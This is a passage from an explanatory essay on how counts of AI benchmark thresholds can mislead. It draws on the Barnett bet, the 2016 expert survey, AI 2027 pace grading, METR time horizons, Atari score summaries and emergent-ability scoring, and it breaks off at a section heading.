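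Barnett also conceded because he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. One reader had already said he would likely lose because of the British government's plan for a £900 million supercomputer. Barnett replied that the billion dollars had to be spent on one training run, not on a machine that could train many models. The detailed rules support him, but the short description of the event mentions "hardware that would cost $1bn", so the reader's interpretation is understandable.

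### Why the thresholds were easier than they looked

Before he conceded, Barnett reviewed his list and concluded that nearly every threshold had been a poor choice. Most of his reasons were facts he could have checked before making the bet.

Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. With 25% as the low reference and 100% as the high one, a score of 80% normalises to 0.73. Barnett thought that 80% wouldn't show high competence at any given task. Another reader disagreed, noting that ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%. Both can be right, because the threshold was demanding for a person, but the trend in AI scores suggested that models would soon pass it.

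For MATH, Barnett had relied on the benchmark paper's description of the problems as difficult, and on sample problems that people had picked out for blog posts. When he later downloaded the questions, he estimated that about 80% were routine exercises. A model that got all of those right would need only half of the remaining problems to reach 90%. The 6.9% record had also come from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old model, so it was weak evidence of what the best models of 2022 could do.

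DeepMind's AlphaCode paper showed that a program could pass all the tests for an APPS problem without being correct. For the training run, Barnett had overlooked that the computing power used in the largest runs was doubling every six months. Another three and a half years at that rate would be seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase. He also came to suspect that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had attended the IMO, had exaggerated how hard it is to win gold there.

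He had wanted the Tesla threshold to mean roughly "drives as well as a person", and 100,000 miles had sounded like a long way, but most drivers cover much more than that in a lifetime. The dish-washing robot was the only event he still stood by.

Barnett wrote this after the jump on MATH, so hindsight probably influenced it. If AI progress had stalled in 2022, the point about the computing trend would look naive now. But the problems with MATH and APPS don't depend on what happened later. Anyone setting a threshold on a benchmark should first read a random sample of its questions, which takes an afternoon.

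### What losing the bet meant

Barnett said he had learned much more from the MATH result about how easy the benchmark was than about language models. A reader replied that this should worry him more, since it meant existing models had been better at mathematics than anyone had noticed.

Another reader argued that Barnett, having lost the bet, should accept the original claim that AI would become dangerous between 2025 and 2029, but he refused. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The bet used benchmarks because people who disagreed about AI's economic effects could still agree on what a score was. If AI had failed to reach two of the seven thresholds, that would have been good evidence against imminent AGI. Reaching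 them was weaker evidence for imminent AGI, because Barnett expected AI to pass all of these tests well before it could reshape the economy.

### The wording and the purpose of the seven events

After Barnett and Besiroglu paid, nobody needed to rule on each of the seven events. Doing so would have been difficult, because each event could technically fail to occur even though AI plainly had the ability, or technically occur without showing much about what AI could do.

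| Event | How it could miss on a technicality | How it could happen without showing much |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The developer publishes only the average, or one subject stays at 79% | Good guessing lifts the score |
| Training run | The company keeps its computing secret | A wasteful run produces a mediocre model |
| MATH | The model used code to calculate | The model solves mostly routine problems |
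| APPS | Developers stop reporting results on it | Incorrect programs pass weak tests |
| IMO gold | Nobody can show that the questions were new to the system | The system is useless outside olympiad problems |
| Robot | The demonstration doesn't report a failure rate | A huge padded machine sorts the dishes |
| Tesla | Another company gets there first, or Tesla doesn't publish the figures | Tesla's judgement of what counts as a major mistake is generous |

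A reader suggested a padded machine that would fill a room, pull out the cutlery with an electromagnet and separate the dishes in a wind tunnel. The rules ban pre-programmed movements but don't require the robot to fit in a kitchen. Barnett and Besiroglu planned to settle disputes by emailing the work's lead author to ask whether the system met the conditions.

The size of AI companies' training runs can be hard to establish. The forecasting group AI Futures Project guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but stressed that it was very uncertain. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked the prediction as a miss a year later and now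 describes it as "overtaken by events".

Even if a company has spent $1 billion on one model, the threshold might not be met under the bet's rule. The rule uses the estimated number of operations in the run, priced at the lowest rate offered by three cloud providers, with a correction for falling prices if the run is more than two years old. The same model can therefore meet one "$1 billion on one model" threshold and not another.

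### The 2016 survey and its 32 milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu chose their own events, while the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about milestones that the surveyors had written. For each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay, the researchers estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

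In February 2023, a forecasting researcher judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9, so they were nearly right about the total.

The Brier score gives a less flattering picture. It is the average of the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The reviewer rounded each expert forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities (or up to 10% if it was lower than that), which gives this calculation:

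| Forecast | Milestones | Reached | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. Someone who knew only that about 31% of the milestones would be reached, and gave each of them a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody in 2016 knew the 31% figure, and the rounding makes the experts look more cautious than they were. Their forecasts did better than slower or faster versions would have. Expecting everything to take 1.5 times as long would have scored 0.26, and expecting it 1.5 times sooner would have scored 0.29. So the experts got the overall speed about right, but had only a modest idea of which milestones would come first.

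AI moved faster than the experts expected in writing and programming and slower in games and robotics, a difference that the total of 10 of 32 does not show. It had reached none of the three physical robotics milestones, which were folding laundry, assembling LEGO and beating a human in a 5-kilometre race. Of the seven milestones for winning games, it had reached only the one for poker.

### Two changed judgements

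The reviewer's first version gave a Brier score of 0.19. The score rose to 0.21 after a reader persuaded him to change two of his judgements.

The first was about the video game StarCraft. The milestone required AI to beat the best human players at least half the time, working from a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and it didn't take the screen image as its input. The reviewer had counted the milestone as reached, then changed it to not reached.

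The second milestone was an AI that can briefly explain its play in any computer game that machines play well. The reviewer changed it from not reached to reached after ChatGPT explained its moves in Scrabble and described ten seconds of *Montezuma's Revenge* that he had asked it to imagine. That seems like thin evidence, since the second test didn't involve actual play.

The two changes cancelled out in the count, which stayed at 10 of 32, but they raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score because the forecast was 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 whichever way the judgement goes. The forecast for explaining games was 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over the 32 forecasts, that rise accounts for the entire increase in the score.

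Other disputes were about the meaning of single words. One milestone asked for Python code that sorts a list, from a system "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models had seen many sorting programs in training. The reviewer argued that "given" referred to what the system receives when it does the task, while a colleague in the field argued that language models shouldn't count. The word "feasible" was also hard to interpret. AI hadn't beaten people at *Angry Birds*, but probably because no big lab had seriously tried. The reviewer counted only what labs had publicly done, which he accepted was stricter than the survey's wording.

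The cut-off date also affected the result. He marked the high-school essay as not reached, but soon agreed that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, released just after his cut-off, could write one. Including it would have made the count 11 and the Brier score 0.24, barely better than giving every item a 50% chance.

A 2022 survey gives another reason for caution. Experts estimated that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. The reader who had questioned the StarCraft judgement took this as a sign that the 2016 group had just been lucky. That's hard to rule out with only 32 related milestones.

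### Measuring pace instead of counting

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating programming and then AI research by the end of 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

The overall answer was about 0.65. Here are three of the predictions behind it:

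| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| About $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025, from $300 billion in April | OpenAI reached it by October |

A threshold count would be 1 of 3 at the scenario's own dates and 2 of 3 by the end of the year, because the valuation threshold was met late. The pace measure distinguishes between the two misses. Valuation took about six months to rise as much as it did in two months in the scenario, while the coding benchmark gained only 2.5 of the expected 13 percentage points. This is more useful than a count for someone who wants to know whether the scenario is a year late or wrong.

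The overall pace depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Across all fifteen, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because it considered computing power less central than what AI can do with it. That reason is sensible, but someone who disagreed could report that the scenario was nearly on time.

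Progress on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, where the curve was drawn incorrectly.

Another prediction, about how much AI would speed up the work of AI researchers, depended on a baseline that was later revised. After the scenario was published, a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, so the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old one for the start of the year. Progress measured from the old baseline was therefore almost zero, although the group believed that the speed-up had grown a lot over the year. In a reply to a reader, the group said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

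### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the pace estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may have come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, since the coding benchmark had been one of the worst results. Their biggest error was now a prediction about public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it. They may well be right that people were paying more attention than the survey indicated. Still, most forecasters find it easier to see a measure's faults after it has gone against them, so it helps that the prediction stayed on the list.

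By November the same group thought reality had overtaken the scenario in one important respect. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to confidential research and data on unreleased models. It found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, though it was unsure of that number. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a chance of less than 4%.

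The 65% covers revenue, computing and benchmarks in 2025, while the five months refers only to how much AI is accelerating AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario. An average over fifteen predictions, like a count of them, gave little warning that the one about research acceleration was about to move so quickly.

### How far past the threshold

The AI Digest, an online publication about AI, ran a forecasting survey for 2025 with 421 participants. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the general public did. Epoch AI's review of the results compares the median forecasts with what had happened by the end of the year. The last column of this table uses each median forecast as a threshold.

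| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | met |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | missed |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | met |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | met |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | met |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | met |
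| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | missed |

The count is 5 of 7, which correctly suggests that the forecasters were a bit too cautious overall. But revenue, which was nearly double the forecast, counts equally with the FrontierMath score, which passed by 0.7 percentage points. That margin would be two problems on a test of 300.

The close results also depended on when people made their forecasts and how the models were tested. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from people who answered after that was about 10% too high, so a threshold based on their answers would have been missed. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch got at most 18.7% for the same model and used its own tests for the final result. On RE-Bench, the 1.13 came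 from running Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thought newer models might have done better.

The miss on SWE-bench Verified is hard to interpret. The problems solved by any model in Epoch's own runs added up to 87% of the benchmark, just below the forecast of 88%. Epoch doubted that faulty questions explained the result, since earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more plausible, because it found serious faults in more than half of the problems it examined. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this benchmark, so two groups of forecasters missed a threshold that may have been close to the highest score a model could honestly get.

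The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI raised three. It removed the fourth, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that question had no answer. Only a rule written beforehand would settle whether to count the result as 3 of 3 or 3 of 4. The forecasters had given the three increases chances of 60%, 65% and 30%. The 30% was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where they had underestimated how much AI could help people without expert training.

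Participants could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, so people who missed the exact score had mostly allowed for the error. For revenue, only 58% did. The forecasters were both wrong about revenue and overconfident, which is a more serious failure than missing a benchmark score by a few points.

### Partial hits and late hits

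The State of AI Report has the longest-running of these scorecards, having ended each edition since 2018 with predictions for the next twelve months. Of the 69 predictions it has graded, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials get half credit.

A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. Partials matter most in the latest round, where the ten predictions made in 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if only hits count, 45% if partials get half credit and 70% if they get full credit. The forecasters grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials. They also publish a reason for every verdict and leave the original wording unchanged, so readers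 can regrade the list themselves.

Deadlines also affect what a list records. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A threshold count with no deadline would have added the prediction three years later, but the scorecard never will, because it measures whether forecasts came true on time. Both records are useful, but a reader who mistook the scorecard for a threshold count would conclude that chips never became part of the dispute.

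The total is also a poor measure of forecasting skill, because the predictions came without probabilities. The authors say they prefer to predict unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. Getting 33 of 69 predictions right would be remarkable if well-informed people would have given each one a 20% chance, which implies about 14 hits, but poor if they would have given each one 70%, which implies about 48.

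## How much the count depends on where the thresholds are set

On the four made-up tests from earlier, the count rose from 1 of 4 in June 2025 to 3 of 4 in June 2026. Other thresholds would have given very different counts for the same scores.

| Thresholds | Mathematics | Office tasks | Video game | Speech errors | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 60% | 2 hours | 10,000 | 6% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
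| Original | 80% | 8 hours | 10,000 | 3% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Higher | 90% | 8 hours | 15,000 | 2% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

A reader who saw only the lower list, or only the higher one, would think AI had made no progress that year.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a list has 100 benchmarks whose best scores, put on a common scale, follow a normal distribution. Over one year, every score rises by half a standard deviation.

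| Common threshold | Share met before | Share met after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the old mean | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |
| 1 below | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| At the old mean | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 1 above | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |

The improvement is the same in every row, but the count rises from 50 to 69 with one threshold and from 2 to 7 with another. For small improvements, the gain is proportional to the height of the bell curve at the threshold, because only scores that were just below the threshold cross it. Percentage increases can also mislead. The share that meets the highest threshold nearly triples, even though its gain in points is the second smallest.

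The same arithmetic can create a false trend. If scores rise by half a standard deviation a year, the count at the highest threshold goes 2, 7, 16, 31, 50, 69, 84, 93, 98. It gains about 4 in the first year, 19 in the fourth and 4 again in the eighth. Someone watching the count would report an acceleration and then a slowdown, even though the scores rose steadily.

### School proficiency rates

American schools ran into this problem. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required states to report the percentage of pupils who reached a "proficient" score, and each state chose its own cut score. Andrew Ho showed in *The Problem With "Proficiency"* (2008) that these percentages gave an unrepresentative picture of trends in test scores. The choice of cut score could change the apparent size of a gap between two groups of pupils, and whether the gap seemed to be growing or shrinking.

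Suppose two groups have average scores one standard deviation apart. Both improve by half a standard deviation, so the gap between their averages stays the same. The cut scores below are in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two original averages.

| Cut score | Stronger group | Weaker group | Gap in proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−1) | 93.3% → 97.7% | 69.1% → 84.1% | 24.2 → 13.6 points |
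| Middle (0) | 69.1% → 84.1% | 30.9% → 50.0% | 38.3 → 34.1 points |
| High (1.5) | 15.9% → 30.9% | 2.3% → 6.7% | 13.6 → 24.2 points |

The weaker group seems to be catching up fast if the cut score is low and falling behind if it is high, so a state could report either trend from the same pupils' answers.

Comparing threshold counts for two groups of AI models, such as American and Chinese ones, can lead to the same mistake. If both groups improve equally, the weaker group will seem to catch up on a list of easy thresholds and fall behind on a list of hard ones. Ho advised looking at the whole distribution of scores, which for AI means publishing the scores as well as the count.

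### One set of Atari results, summarised three ways

Researchers who trained AI to play Atari games in the 2010s published scores for each game, so readers can easily compare different summaries of the same results. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind (2015) tested their program DQN on 49 games. They set random play at 0% and a professional games tester's score at 100%, and reported that DQN scored more than 75% on 29 of the games. Readers can use the individual scores to count how many games DQN passed at other thresholds.

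| Threshold, as a share of the tester's score | Games met |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37 of 49 |
| 75% | 29 of 49 |
| 100% | 23 of 49 |
| 200% | 14 of 49 |

With the threshold at 75%, DQN succeeded on a clear majority of the games. At 100%, it fell just short of half.

DQN scored lower than the human tester on more than half the games, even though its mean score was 241%, where 100% is the tester's level. Three games (*Video Pinball*, *Boxing* and *Breakout*) account for almost half of that mean, and without them it drops to 135%. In *Video Pinball*, the tester scored 17,298 points, barely more than the 16,257 from random play, so DQN's 42,684 became 2,539%.

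The median was 93%, a much fairer description of a typical game. But it would still be 93% if DQN had scored zero on all 24 games below the median, so it doesn't show how badly DQN did on its worst games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored 0%. The count at 75% doesn't show this either, because 0% and the 69% on *Asterix* both fall below the threshold.

Five years later, which program came out best depended on which of these summaries was used. DeepMind's Agent57 (Badia and colleagues, 2020) was the first program to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set. MuZero, another DeepMind program, had higher averages but beat the baseline on fewer games.

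| Program | Mean | Median | Games above the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | about 4,770% | about 1,930% | 57 of 57 |
| MuZero | about 5,660% | about 2,380% | 51 of 57 |

MuZero scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its enormous scores on other games kept its mean high. The count is the better summary for someone who wants a program that can handle any game, but it leaves out how much play the program needed to pass each threshold. Agent57 needed about 78 billion frames, or roughly 41 years of play at normal speed, before it passed the baseline on *Skiing*.

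Whether a program reached "human level" also depended on which human it was compared with. DeepMind's tester had practised each game for about two hours. Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde (2019) used human world records instead, and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate. On *Breakout*, the record is 864 points, the highest score possible, so DQN's 401 points fall from 1,327% of the human score to 46%. On *Video Pinball*, where the record is more than 89 million, DQN falls from 2,539% to 0.03%.

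Both baselines are reasonable, since the tester represents someone who has just picked up the game and the record holder represents the best anyone has managed. A threshold defined only as "human level" could refer to either, and on some games the two scores differ by a factor of thousands.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the current measure where the choice of threshold matters most. It has a cut-off built into it, because someone must decide how often a model has to succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure it used until the autumn of 2026:

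1. Collect more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark.
2. Pay skilled people to do most of them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the other tasks, use experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
3. Run the model six times on each task, and have people review runs that look like cheating.
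4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.

In the notation used for the capabilities index, the curve is

chance of success on a task of length t = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where β is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the length at which it crosses 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It would therefore have passed a threshold of "1 hour at 50%" but not one of "1 hour at 80%". If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, these two numbers would imply a horizon of about 2 minutes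 at 95% and 7 seconds at 99%. The last figure is unreliable, since a curve fitted mostly to hard tasks is poor evidence of how often a model fails on easy ones, but it illustrates how much the required success rate matters.

### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at around 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Some commentators said the model had broken the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate, and that METR's existing tasks could still measure plenty of further progress if it required 80% or 95%. He also thinks that reliability is the main problem with today's AI, and that a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address it.

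METR has practical reasons for not using much higher success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter much more, because if a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect model can't score above 99%. Near 50%, a single bad task usually moves the estimate less, and every run is informative because the model could either succeed or fail.

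The 50% is also an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success can differ from one task to the next. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it was reliable on some tasks of that length, though a user might not know in advance which ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the use, since a programmer who checks all the output can discard the failures, while a company that sends it straight to customers can't.

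METR's other defence is that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If so, requiring 80% success instead of 50% mostly delays when AI reaches a threshold. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon, a delay of about 14 months if horizons double every four months. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, closer to two doublings below its 50% horizon, so the delay would be about eight months.

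Marcus is right that a 50% success rate is a low bar for most jobs, and that a stricter bar would have kept the old tasks useful for longer. But at the pace of progress then, the extra room he pointed to between 4 and 16 hours would have lasted only about eight months. A list with thresholds on the time horizon should probably include both the 50% success rate and a stricter one.

### An interval from 5 to 66 hours

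METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a threshold list had one entry for each doubling of the horizon, three or four entries would fall within that interval.

| Threshold | Central estimate (12 hours) | Whole interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 hours | met | met |
| 8 hours | met | undecided |
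| 16, 32 and 64 hours | missed | undecided |
| 128 hours | missed | missed |

The central estimate gives a count of 4 of 8 thresholds, but any count from 3 to 7 is consistent with the interval. Most of the thresholds people care about, such as a working day, 24 hours or a 40-hour week, fall inside that interval.

The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do many of the hardest tasks, and METR had too few harder ones to show where the model would fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports that METR had 19 software tasks it thought would take people more than 8 hours, only five of which people had done under timed conditions. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six runs, but only four every time. Its score on the long tasks is therefore 74% if one success in six is enough, or 21% if all six runs must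 succeed.

On an ordinary benchmark, the error bars shrink as scores approach 100%, which can make a saturated test look precise. Cotra likes that the error bars on METR's time horizon widen instead when METR runs out of hard tasks, because METR is then less certain about the model.

Small changes also moved the estimate. METR first published 14.5 hours, then reduced it to about 12 in March after finding a modelling mistake. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that one task more or less could have changed the original figure to something like 8 or 20 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A single task could therefore have determined whether the estimate reached a 16-hour threshold.

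According to METR (2026), noise in the human completion times probably makes the most capable models' 50% horizons too long and their 80% horizons too short. By one method, correcting for this would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A 30% cut would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 8.4, just above an 8-hour threshold.

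The count also depends on whose working time is measured. Witkin calculates in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original study had only about three successful human attempts per task, from people recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid by the hour. METR says its times are probably too long for experts who already know the project, because its testers lacked that background. If such experts were twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would halve, and AI would reach every threshold one doubling later. The growth rate would stay the same, but many dates would be several months later.

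### METR's November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks, which are expensive. Lee calculated that paying one person to do one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a programmer willing to spend a month on it.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with tasks far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits fairly well with the February estimate of 12 hours, which at that pace would reach 40 hours by about mid-August. OpenAI released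 Astra in September.

The update also included open-ended tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold of "40 hours on software tasks" would therefore have raised the count this autumn, while "designs a test that METR would use" would not have.

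In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores ever on Epoch's capabilities index. The count of zero helps show whether AI can replace Epoch's staff today, but not whether the models are slowly getting closer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Here is the count for these two groups of tasks at four possible thresholds.

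| Success rate required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 30% | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 40% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 50% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, and a 50% threshold would have recorded neither.

At stricter success rates, results from real work look much worse. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real internal tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. AI had therefore met the threshold "1 hour at 80% success" on METR's tasks by the spring, but still missed it on internal tasks at two of the companies that build it. Naam's adjustment involves some guesswork, since it is hard to know how many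 failures unclear requests or broken tools caused, but OpenAI's adjusted figure would have to be almost four times as long to reach an hour.

### When a cut-off makes progress look sudden

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. This worried AI safety researchers, because an ability that appears without warning is hard to prepare for.

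Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

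| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The first column rises smoothly. On a test of 100 such questions, a model would probably score zero at 50% or 60% and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real results. When they scored GPT-3-style models' arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps mostly turned into steady improvement. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by choosing a strict enough rule.

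Wei answered that all-or-nothing scoring is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and a close answer like 37 doesn't help them. For the user, the ability does arrive suddenly, even if the model's underlying performance improved smoothly.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply. They trained a series of models and compared their test results with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On several tests, the models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The pattern remained with smooth scoring rules such as the Brier score. The choice of scoring rule therefore explains many jumps, but probably not all of them.

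Even smooth progress can be hard to forecast. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at multiple-choice tests. A larger model may give steadily more probability to the right answer, but whether it picks that answer also depends on the probability it gives to each wrong one, which is much harder to predict.

A threshold count can involve two cut-offs. The marking scheme scores each nearly correct answer as zero, and the threshold then turns the overall score into a hit or a miss. If a count suddenly rises, it is worth checking a finer measure of the same ability before concluding that AI has made a leap.

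### Several thresholds on each benchmark

One remedy is to put several thresholds on each benchmark, so that at least one is usually close to the current score. This works quite well, but the spacing matters. Suppose AI's time horizon is 1 hour in the first year and doubles every year, reaching 32 hours in the sixth.

| Thresholds (hours) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
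| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Both lists end at 6 of 6, but one shows steady progress and the other an explosion, because the pace of the count depends on where the lists' makers set the thresholds. Counting was supposed to avoid the choice between measuring in hours and measuring in doublings, but setting the thresholds involves the same choice.

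A benchmark with six thresholds counts six times as much as a benchmark with one. The simplest solution is to report each benchmark separately, for example as "4 of 6 on office tasks, 1 of 3 on robotics".

A full performance profile removes the need to choose a threshold. For DQN, it would show both the huge scores and the games where the program made little or no progress, but most readers want a shorter summary than a curve.

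A simpler check is to recount with every threshold slightly easier and slightly harder, and publish the range. On the four made-up tests, making every threshold 10% easier leaves the June 2026 count at 3. Making every threshold 10% harder cuts it to 1, because the mathematics score of 85% is below the new threshold of 88% and the speech error rate of 2.8% is above the new limit of 2.7%. The June 2025 count is 1 in all three cases. The rise from 1 to 3 therefore depends on two narrow passes, which readers could not see from the count alone. A 10% change means something different on each scale, so the group should fix the size of these shifts in advance, along with the thresholds.

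### Cotra's paired bars

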